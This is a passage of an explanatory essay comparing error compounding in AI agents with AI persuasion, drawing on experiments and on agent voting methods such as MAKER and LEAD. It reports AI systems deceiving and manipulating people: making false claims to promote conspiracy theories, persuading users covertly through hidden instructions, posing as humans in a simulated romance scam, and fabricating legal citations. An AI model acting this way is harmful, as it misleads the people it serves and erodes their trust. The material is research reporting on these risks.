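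The inaccurate claims were more likely a by-product of making so many claims. People tolerated them, and a false claim may have persuaded about as well as a true one. False claims could still have made messages slightly less persuasive, because the comparison between conditions tested whether they made messages more persuasive.

### Does every extra claim help?

Although each extra required step makes an agent's task more likely to fail, extra claims seem to make a persuader more likely to succeed. The best evidence for this comes from a contest between models and people.

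*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, models and human persuaders tried to change people's opinions on ten British policy issues. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

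For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the AI's lead to 4.1 points. The AI had been writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

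Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. Each doubling of claims adds about the same amount of persuasion, so each extra claim still helps, but less than the one before. The unrestricted AI made three times as many claims as the slowed one and was 4.2 points more persuasive, or about 2.6 points per doubling. By contrast, adding steps to an agent's task makes it less likely to finish without a mistake. If it is 99% reliable at each step, its chance of doing so is 89% over 12 steps and 69% over 37.

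Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might make a message more persuasive, but can't tell from their data which are right. Each claim may persuade people a little more. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one.

In the second explanation, a message needs only one convincing claim to persuade a reader. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of convincing a given reader. The chance that at least one succeeds is 46% with 12 claims and 85% with 37. A claim that fails does no damage, because the others don't depend on it. If a model gives a false figure for hospital waiting times, its next claim, about the cost of nursing, can still persuade.

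People's own accounts also suggest that information persuaded them. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories, reports that people whose belief had fallen mostly credited the AI's facts, evidence and logic. Far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise. Those who had not changed their minds often complained that the AI offered too little depth or evidence. People gave these explanations afterwards, and they don't always know what persuaded them.

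The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, though. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 claims but only tied with them. The restriction also gave people more time to think of objections, which may explain part of the AI's drop in persuasiveness.

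Adding weak arguments doesn't always help either, as Obermaier and Koch's railway experiment showed. But readers there could see that a less curvy route was a minor benefit. Readers are much worse at spotting a false statistic. In the contest with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion.

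The final experiment measured donations. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect when people made a new decision about giving. The AI's effect on political opinions also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 points over five to ten months. This fading may matter less to fundraisers, because the charity still keeps the original gift.

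### When the conclusion is false

A model arguing for a policy can usually find true facts to support it, but this is harder when the model is arguing for a false claim.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size was not significant. However, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

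The ordinary GPT-4o promoted conspiracies just as readily. In a further experiment, the team told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table compares the two experiments that used the ordinary model. Claims count as false if they scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy, a stricter standard than the one in the political study.

| | Free to mislead | Told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
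| Arguing for the theory: false claims | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Arguing for the theory: change in belief | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| Arguing against the theory: false claims | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Arguing against the theory: change in belief | −12.9 | −11.0 |

The model's ability to promote the theories fell by more than half, while its ability to argue against them hardly changed. It made about 12 substantive claims per conversation in both experiments, so the drop wasn't simply due to it making fewer claims. This is the best evidence here that false claims can sometimes help persuade people. It isn't conclusive, because the instruction may also have made the model argue more cautiously, and the two experiments used separate groups of people.

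The two sets of results are compatible. A campaigner for better hospital funding has plenty of true evidence and gains little by making up claims. Someone who wants to prove that the government controls people with aircraft vapour trails has very little true evidence, so banning false claims removes much of their argument.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested false conclusions more directly, using questions with one correct answer. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the last discussion was about a question the student had felt unsure of, and GPT-4.5 always argued for the answer the student had rejected. It persuaded the students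 82% of the time when that answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that was not significant.

Truth helped mainly when people were already confident. Jones and colleagues estimate from all four experiments combined that a true answer had an advantage of only about 1 percentage point when people were 50% confident in their own answer, but about 17 points when they were 90% confident. Nearly all of this advantage came from people who were confident in a correct answer and refused to change it. Someone who already knows the answer can check what the AI writes, but people often consult an AI because they don't know.

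The models nearly always lost when they made the mistake of admitting that the other person was right. When a model and a participant disagreed at the start, the model won 71% of the time if it held its position and 8% of the time if it conceded. This fits the 2024 finding that a message has to argue for its assigned side. The models conceded in only 4% of their conversations, most often on a question about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its ten-day size. The answer is day nine, and more than half of the models that had to argue for day five conceded. GPT-5, which the team used in the last experiment with a revised set of questions, never conceded in 702 conversations.

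### Does a bad record catch up with the persuader?

Jones and colleagues' experiments mainly tested whether people stop listening to an adviser that keeps being wrong. The AI argued for the correct answer on either all or none of the four questions before the last one, though for some participants it was right half the time. The table shows how often the AI then changed people's answer to the last question.

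| Last question | Participants learned the correct answers as they went | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | no | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confident and right | yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant confident and right | no | 38% | 48% |

Four wrong answers in a row made the AI much less persuasive, but only if people found out that the answers were wrong. Without that feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The first two rows come from separate experiments. In the last two rows, the researchers randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, which makes the comparison stronger.

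Even with feedback, some people kept following bad advice. In the first experiment, students rated the adviser that had always been wrong an average of 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them accepted its answer to the last question. The stakes were low, since nobody earned money for being right, and the five conversations were in a single sitting. People might be more careful with an adviser whose mistakes had harmed them.

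These results help explain why errors combine differently in the two jobs. A missing order breaks the later steps of a migration even if nobody notices it, whereas a false claim in a conversation weakens later claims only if the listener discovers it. The claims are then no longer independent, because the listener starts to doubt the true ones too.

### Warnings and corrections

People could be more guarded from the start if they knew they were talking to an AI. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure that users know this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether knowing this makes people harder to persuade. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot running on GPT-5.6, which used facts and evidence to argue for one of 60 policies. Chatbots had been especially persuasive on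 these policies in the 2025 study.

The chatbot moved opinion by nearly the same amount with a prominent "AI-generated" label (13.1 points) as without any notice (12.6 points). The label added little information, since 98% of those who saw no label also realised they were talking to an AI.

A third group saw the label along with a warning that the chatbot's instructions were to change their opinion and to hide that aim. The warning, which included part of the instructions, cut the effect to 6.3 points. People in this group reported looking harder for flaws and arguing back more in their heads. But the warning didn't identify any false claims, so it may have made people resist accurate information too. The experiment can't show which part of the warning mattered most, or whether people would start to ignore it after seeing it many times.

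After the conversations that promoted conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them and used a second AI conversation to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points lower than before the study. One participant initially thought there was a 49% chance that the government was using vapour trails to control people. That estimate rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

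These conditions were close to ideal for a correction, though. Everyone received the correction right after being misled, in a tailored conversation with the same kind of persuasive AI. A newspaper report on the charity's 5,000 meals would reach only some of the people who read the letter, and some of them would already have donated by then.

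## When does persuasion also become a chain that can break?

Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to read a message or talk to a model, then ask for their views straight away. A charity doesn't pay people to read its letters, so they have to choose to open one before it can persuade them. The charity also needs them to donate, which takes more than a change of mind.

### From the inbox to the gift

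For the letter to bring in a gift, the email has to arrive and the recipient has to open it. The letter then has to make that person want to give, the wish has to last until they have a free moment, and they have to complete the payment. The chance of a gift from any one person is therefore a product, like the chance that an agent completes a migration:

chance of a gift = P(arrives) × P(opens) × P(wants to give) × P(still wants to) × P(pays)

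Each probability after the first applies only to people who reached that step. Suppose 90,000 of the 100,000 copies arrive, 20% of the recipients open the email, and the letter makes 5% of those who open it want to give. That leaves 900 people. If a third of them still want to give that evening, and one in six of those completes the payment, the charity receives 50 gifts.

These figures are invented, but they give the typical response rate of 0.05%. With one recipient, the charity would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of a gift. With 100 independent recipients, it would have a 95% chance of getting nothing. With 100,000, it is almost certain to get at least one gift, because it repeats the chain 100,000 times and keeps every success.

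A dull subject line that halves the number of people who open the email also halves the gifts, to 25. A dead donation link sets the last factor to zero in every copy, so a bigger mailing doesn't help.

Researchers face the same losses when they recruit. For the chatbot experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Although the study paid its participants, only 4,423 people, or about one in 1,100, completed the first survey and signed up, which was still enough for a large experiment.

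### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Velez and colleagues wanted to know how much a chatbot can persuade people who aren't required to discuss the topic. They chose universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or AI.

Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the team's own chatbot, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. The team then randomly divided 3,160 of them into two groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of basic income whenever a conversation offered an opening, but at most once per conversation and only in a sentence or two. The other 1,738 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The team set aside 632 of these for a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot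 openly argued against their view, the format most persuasion experiments use.

The covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
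| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| Words about basic income per conversation (median) | 54 | 212 |
| Extra impression that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The 1-point change in the vote could easily be due to chance. If it is real, a company that pushed all its users in the same direction would gain about 10,000 votes for every million users. Velez and colleagues note that effects this small could matter in a close election.

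### Where the effect went

Many participants never received the message, because the chatbot mentioned basic income to only 60% of them. After five weeks it had reached only a third, so the team gave everyone an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Even so, the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations.

If exposure had been the only problem, the covert chatbot should have had 60% of the open conversation's effect, or about 0.22 (0.6 × 0.36). The measured effect was less than a sixth of that. Some of the mentions didn't argue for the assigned side, and only about half of the people who finished the study had a conversation in which the chatbot argued for it. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on the people it reached was 0.068, still only about a fifth of the open conversation's 0.36.

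The mentions were also brief. The sentences about basic income in a covert conversation were together about a quarter as long as those in an open one, which left little room for the facts that make chatbots persuasive. Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to make up for this. The team used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings heard the argument more than twice as often as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

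Some of the effect had probably faded by the final survey. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening within the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect was 0.099, compared with 0.034 for everyone. These people selected themselves by what they talked about, so the comparison is weak. Better evidence comes from a pilot earlier in the summer that paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version arguing that social media is good for mental health moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced version. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero, by about nine weeks.

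Multiplying these losses gives a rough idea of how they could combine. About half of the people heard the argument, the version they heard had a quarter of the words, and about three-fifths of the pilot's effect remained after three weeks. The product 0.36 × 0.51 × 0.25 × 0.6 is about 0.03, close to the measured effect. The agreement may be luck, since nobody knows whether a quarter of the words has a quarter of the effect. Those who heard the argument also heard it between two and three times on average, and the product doesn't account for the repetition.

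Secrecy seems to have mattered mainly because it limited the chatbot to short remarks. Suspicion was probably not the main problem. People with the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to find it biased, but the open conversation changed people's opinions even though they noticed its purpose far more clearly.

A company could tell its chatbot to argue harder, at the risk of driving users away. Even the restrained version made people a little less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it. The team also generated openly persuasive replies to the opening messages of 437 covert conversations. A program that predicts which replies people prefer scored the covert reply higher 67% of the time.

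This was one experiment on one issue, with a deliberately cautious instruction. A company that trained its model to be persuasive might have a larger effect. But the team chose an easy issue and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, so covert persuasion could be less effective in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

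### From a changed mind to an action

Someone who changes their mind may still do nothing about it. The Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues tested this step.

On public policy, conversations with the model changed more minds than the control group's information cards did and made people more likely to agree to sign a petition, but did not significantly increase donations. On investments, the conversations made people more willing to stake a bonus on their chosen plan, but not significantly more likely to ask for professional advice about it. On health supplements, they changed some people's preferences but did not significantly affect whether people paid for a trial or consulted an adviser.

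A shift in opinion therefore doesn't reliably predict what people will do, even a few minutes later. Persuaders can shorten the chain by asking for the action immediately. The Save the Children experiment did this, so the effect of the conversation didn't have to last until people got home.

### When everyone has to agree

The chance of success also depends on how many people the persuader needs. Suppose a single conversation wins over 48% of the people who start out opposed. A campaign that talks to 1,000 opponents can expect about 480 converts. But if an equally persuasive developer needs the consent of all five members of a planning committee, and all five start out opposed and decide independently, the chance of winning them all is 0.48⁵, or about 2.5%.

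| What the developer needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| At least one of the five | 96% |
| A majority | 46% |
| All five | 2.5% |

This is the formula pⁿ with people in place of steps. To have an even chance of persuading all five, the developer would need an 87% chance of persuading each one.

Members of a real committee talk to each other, so their decisions are not independent. If all five always agreed, and sided with the developer 48% of the time, the chance of winning all five would also be 48%. But a single determined opponent could persuade the others to oppose the developer.

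The developer might try again with anyone who refused. If a second conversation also worked 48% of the time, each member would have a 73% chance of agreeing, and there would be about a 21% chance that all five agreed. The actual chance would probably be lower, because people who refuse the first time tend to be the hardest to persuade.

An election also has an all-or-nothing result, but no particular voter has to agree. A candidate who fails to persuade one voter can make up the loss with another, so the campaign can fail with many voters and still win if it persuades enough others.

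### Readers who check

False claims do little harm to a message when readers don't notice them. If a message contains m false claims, and a reader notices each one independently with probability d, the chance that the reader misses them all is

(1 − d)ᵐ

Suppose a message contains three false claims. A casual reader who notices each one 2% of the time has a 94% chance of missing all three. For an opposing lawyer who notices each one 90% of the time, the chance is 0.1%. A persuader who must not be caught by a reader like the lawyer needs every claim to be right, much as an agent needs every required step to be right.

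Lawsuits provide such readers. Judge Katherine Polk Failla describes an example from a New York trademark case in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*. In June 2025 one defendant's lawyer filed a brief that cited at least 13 nonexistent cases and attributed invented quotations to eight real ones. Another defendant's lawyer found the mistakes within two days and reported them to the court when the first lawyer did not withdraw the brief. The first lawyer's reply to the judge contained a false quotation, and a later brief cited another nonexistent case.

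Failla struck the filings and entered a default judgment against the client, so the client lost without a ruling on its defence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) dates the decision to 5 February 2026 and suggests that the client's remaining remedy would be to sue the lawyer for malpractice. Failla later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the problem, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

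*Beyond the Mirage* (2026), an article from the New York State Bar Association, recounts the lawyer's argument that only 14 of 60 cited cases were false. That means about 77% were real. In another New York case, a lawyer told an appeal court that 90% of the citations were accurate, but the court still imposed a $5,000 penalty for the false ones. The most persuasive chatbot conversations on British politics had a lower share of accurate claims, about 70%.

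Courts don't treat every false citation as fatal, though. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of cases in which a court or tribunal found that someone had relied on material invented by AI. In it, many people who represented themselves and cited one or two non-existent cases received only a warning. A Canadian tribunal ignored the argument that relied on an invented case, and a Maryland court struck part of a brief. The lawyers in the two New York cases were penalised after they kept filing false citations despite being alerted to the problem. For a first mistake, a court may respond more like the recruiter who marks down a CV than the database that stops working.

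*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The quarterly number fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves.

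These are only the mistakes somebody caught, so they don't show how many false citations judges miss. Some get far into a case before anyone catches them. In a Georgia case from May 2026, Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as users of AI. The state's supreme court threw out the trial court's order and sent the case back.

### Persuasion over days and weeks

A persuader who stays in contact with someone for weeks has to remember earlier conversations and keep the story consistent. This is more like an agent's task than writing a single letter is, because an early mistake can cause trouble later. But the other person may also come to trust the persuader enough to excuse a mistake.

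*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines this in connection with romance scams, in which criminals build a relationship by text message before asking for money. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI system that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The conversations were platonic and involved no requests for money.

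The volunteers trusted the AI partner more than the human one. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human. The AI had made glaring mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself twice, but the volunteers readily accepted simple excuses about being forgetful. Several had wondered whether they were talking to an AI, but nearly all decided they weren't.

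The study had only 22 volunteers, so the difference between 46% and 18% amounts to about six people. The partners also recommended different apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who may have been less persuasive than experienced scammers. The study required volunteers to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. In real life, some might have lost interest after the first odd message.

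The volunteers' tolerance also depended on not knowing that one partner was an AI. When the researchers revealed this, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight, since small oddities that people had explained away now looked like evidence. The relationship depended on one false belief, that the partner was human. A forgotten name did little damage while that belief lasted, but anything that ended it could destroy the trust built over the previous week.

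A week is too short to show how often that would happen over months. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that the other person discovers the deception. The relationship would have a 93% chance of surviving a week, 55% of surviving 60 days and 16% of surviving 180 days. The daily risk may fall if trust makes people less suspicious over time, or rise if inconsistencies build up in the message history, where the person can reread them.

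A weak step lowers the chance of completing a chain by the same amount wherever it falls, but a later failure wastes more work. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam operations. Their accounts agreed that junior workers make contact and build trust, while senior specialists handle the final stage, when the victim is asked for money. A mistake in a first message loses one of many potential targets, while a mistake at the end can waste weeks of work.

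Long contact doesn't guarantee influence. Participants in the study by Velez and colleagues used a chatbot for three months in all, and eight weeks of passing remarks hardly changed their minds. The AI partner in the scam study held the volunteers' attention for a week, then made a direct request.

### When mistakes matter less

Persuasion tolerates errors when a message reaches many people, they can decide in one sitting, nobody checks the claims, and the persuader needs only some of the recipients to agree. The charity's mailing nearly meets all four conditions.

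Suppose the charity sends the same letter to a foundation whose five trustees must all approve a grant. If each trustee has a 48% chance of liking the proposal, the chance that all five do is about 2.5%. If there is also an even chance that the foundation's accountant checks the number of meals and the trustees reject the application as a result, the chance of approval falls to about 1.3%. If the final vote is also a month away, and each trustee has a 90% chance of still being in favour by then, it falls below 1%.

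## Can an agent catch and repair its own mistakes?

A chain of required steps is much less fragile if something catches mistakes before they ruin the result. Suppose an agent makes an error at a rate e per step, and it or its software catches and fixes a share c of the errors in time. The error rate that matters is then

e × (1 − c)

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and fixes 90% of those errors, 0.1% of steps are left with an unfixed error, the same rate as if it made one-tenth as many errors and fixed none. The 50% step horizon rises from about 69 steps to about 690, and the chance of completing the 40-step migration rises from 67% to 96%.

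Repairs can also cause damage. If the agent breaks one correct step in every 1,000 by trying to fix it, the error rate rises to about 0.2% and the horizon falls to about 350 steps. Real agents also fix far fewer than 90% of their errors. Duan and colleagues' agents recovered without help from just over half of their errors, which would raise a 69-step horizon to about 143.

### Three unreliable machines

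In 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann lectured on how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes fail. The lectures were published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*.

His simplest remedy was to give the same information to three identical machines and accept the majority's answer. If each machine is wrong with probability η, the chance that at least two are wrong is

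3η² − 2η³

In the migration, three copies of the agent could each propose the next command, and ordinary software could run the command that at least two of them agreed on. If each copy made errors independently at a rate of 1%, at least two would be wrong on about 0.03% of steps. The 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, would be about 2,300 steps.

This calculation holds only if the copies make errors independently. If a tenth of each copy's errors are shared by all three, the majority is wrong at least 0.1% of the time, and adding more copies can't lower that figure.

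| Each copy has a 1% error rate | Errors per step after voting | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1% | 69 steps |
| Three copies, independent errors | 0.03% | about 2,300 |
| Three copies, a tenth of errors shared | 0.12% | about 560 |
| Five copies, independent errors | 0.001% | about 70,000 |
| Five copies, a tenth of errors shared | 0.10% | about 690 |

Going from three copies to five makes the horizon 30 times as long if their errors are independent, but less than 25% longer if a tenth of the errors are shared.

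Von Neumann had a further difficulty, because the device that counted the votes was as unreliable as everything else. If it fails with probability ε, the final error rate is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

When the machines and the vote counter each have a 1% error rate, the combined error rate is 1.03%, slightly worse than a single machine's. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compares this problem to the old question of who will watch the watchman. Von Neumann's better solution replaced every wire with a large bundle of wires and repeatedly restored agreement within each bundle. He estimated that parts that failed once in 200 operations could reach an error rate of one in 10²⁰, but only with 60,000 times as many parts.

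Software can count identical commands almost perfectly, so vote counting is seldom the weak point today. It becomes one if another language model must choose the best of three different answers.

It is much less clear that copies of a language model make independent errors. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes a voting system for business tasks, assumes they do because each copy makes different random choices as it writes. But different random choices won't help if the instructions mislead every copy in the same way. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that copies share their training and often their prompt, so many can arrive at the same wrong answer by similar reasoning.

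### A million moves without an error

Voting has had its most striking success so far on the Towers of Hanoi, a children's puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for temporary storage and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Leading models that wrote out the whole solution in one go could usually handle five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, before their success rate collapsed.

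Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, made a separate call to the model for every move. Each call gave the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned one move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next call. No call included the history of earlier moves, so a record of past mistakes could not make new ones more likely.

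The software collected answers for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the first three answers matched, it went on to the next move. If p is the chance that a single vote is right, and all the wrong votes go to one rival answer, the chance of choosing correctly with a required lead of k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The model, GPT-4.1 mini, made roughly one error per 1,000 answers. Without voting, its chance of getting through a million moves would have been practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes would have raised that chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raised it to about 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step.

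MAKER also discarded suspicious answers before counting votes. These were any that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format, even if the software could have interpreted them. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. They were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which are the errors that voting is least able to correct.

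One move still needed 18 votes. The right answer was to move disk 2, but the model repeatedly treated the disk at the bottom of a peg as the one on top, and so proposed moving disk 13. The wrong answers also gave the resulting position in two different forms, and because the software counted only exact matches, it split their votes between two candidates.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the errors are independent. Each test produced only about ten errors, so the two tests could easily have had none in common even if each error had a one-in-ten chance of recurring.

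The run took more than three million calls. A small model was the best choice because the number of calls mattered more than the accuracy of each one. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that the more expensive reasoning models they considered would have cost more in total even if they had never made an error. Because the calls for each vote can run in parallel, voting increased the cost much more than the waiting time.

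### Why the puzzle suited the method

MAKER's instructions contained a complete strategy for solving the puzzle, so it didn't have to work one out. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not moved that disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve it. A few lines of ordinary code could follow the same strategy. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and explain that they wanted to test whether a model could carry out a plan reliably.

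The moves were also about equally difficult, and the error rate hardly changed as the team added disks. Because each move had only one correct answer, the software could count votes by comparing text. In a database migration, someone has to devise the plan, and some steps are much harder than others. Votes are also harder to count by comparing text, because two correct programs for calculating an invoice may have no lines in common.

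The team has begun to test whether a model can break up a task by itself. In a small experiment, copies of the model voted both on how to divide a multiplication into simpler parts and on the answers. The system got every five-digit multiplication right and about 95% of the six-digit ones, but it isn't known how well this would work on tasks less tidy than arithmetic.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

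*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes a puzzle on which making a separate model call for each move fails after fewer than 200 moves. In Checkers Jumping, n red pieces and n blue pieces start at opposite ends of a row with one empty space between them. The two colours must swap places by sliding or jumping forward, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The models again received a full strategy.

With one move per call, OpenAI's o4-mini could not reliably solve boards with more than 11 pieces a side (143 moves), even with MAKER's voting rule. It was nearly perfect on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. These errors usually happened because the model left out a piece when copying a long row of red ones, so the board it passed on was too short. The next call received only that board, with nothing to show that a piece was missing.

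Voting makes a step less reliable when the model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one. Suppose it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If an answer must lead by three votes to win, the right answer wins only 23% of the time. If it must lead by ten, the right answer wins less than 2% of the time. But on the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any move, so extra votes always helped.

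Pushkin and Abbé's solution, LEAD, first asks the model for the next move several times independently. If the answers all match, it accepts that move. If they don't, it asks the model to write out the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts the move already made, then decides the disputed move by a vote among the remaining sequences.

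A model that looks ahead can detect when a move leads to an impossible position. Starting earlier also helps, because some moves are difficult only when they come first. With 15 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

With LEAD, o4-mini solved the 13-piece puzzle (195 moves) in 76% of attempts. It succeeded in 28% without the longer lookahead, and in none without combining sequences from different starting points. MAKER avoided long contexts because they bring more errors, but these results show that a model can need a little context to correct an error.

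The improvement took many more tokens. For the 13-piece puzzle, o4-mini used about 0.5 million tokens per attempt with one answer per move, 1.5 million with voting, and 7 million with LEAD. LEAD can also miss a mistake if all the first answers share it. This happened so often with GPT-5.2 on 17 pieces a side that Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first answers to 70 per move, and each attempt used about 44 million tokens.

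Mixing models might be a cheaper remedy. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had trouble with largely different moves, so models voting together should share fewer errors than copies of one model would.

### When one success is enough

Voting treats agreement as a sign of being right. A verifier is a check that tells a correct result from a wrong one, such as a test suite or a proof checker, and it can pick out a single correct answer among many wrong ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

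1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

An agent with a 67% chance of completing the migration has a 96% chance of at least one success in three attempts, if each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the database. An agent that succeeds only 10% of the time has a 99% chance of at least one success in 44 attempts. If a reliable verifier can identify a successful attempt, the failed ones can be discarded, which makes the job more like the charity's mailing.

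An agent needs far fewer steps to finish a task if the verifier can be used often. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and the agent is 99% reliable on each. If the work can be checked only at the end, the agent will need about 23,000 complete attempts on average, or 23 million steps, to succeed once. With a check after every 100 steps, it repeats only the failed blocks and takes about 2,700 steps on average. With a check after every step, it takes about 1,010.

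One false line can invalidate a mathematical proof, but a model can recover from such mistakes when a proof checker such as Lean tests its work. Lean accepts a proof only if every line follows from fixed rules, so the model can write thousands of faulty proofs without harm and needs only one that passes. Lean's error messages also show where a proof failed, so the model can often keep the part that worked.

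Repeated attempts help less if they tend to fail together, as attempts at the same task often did in METR's data. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a formula for this. Let ε be the failure rate of one attempt, ρ the share of cases in which all attempts succeed or fail together, and r the chance that the verifier picks out a correct attempt if there is one. As the number of attempts grows, the failure rate approaches

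(1 − r) + rρε

For the migration, ε is about 33%. If ρ is 20% and r is 95%, the agent will still fail about 11% of the time, no matter how many attempts it makes.

### The checks behind the Bun port

A large software project in 2026 combined several of these methods. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, the web's main programming language, outside a browser, consisted of 535,496 lines in the language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) rejects many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Anthropic's Claude did this in 11 days, with about 64 running at once at the peak.

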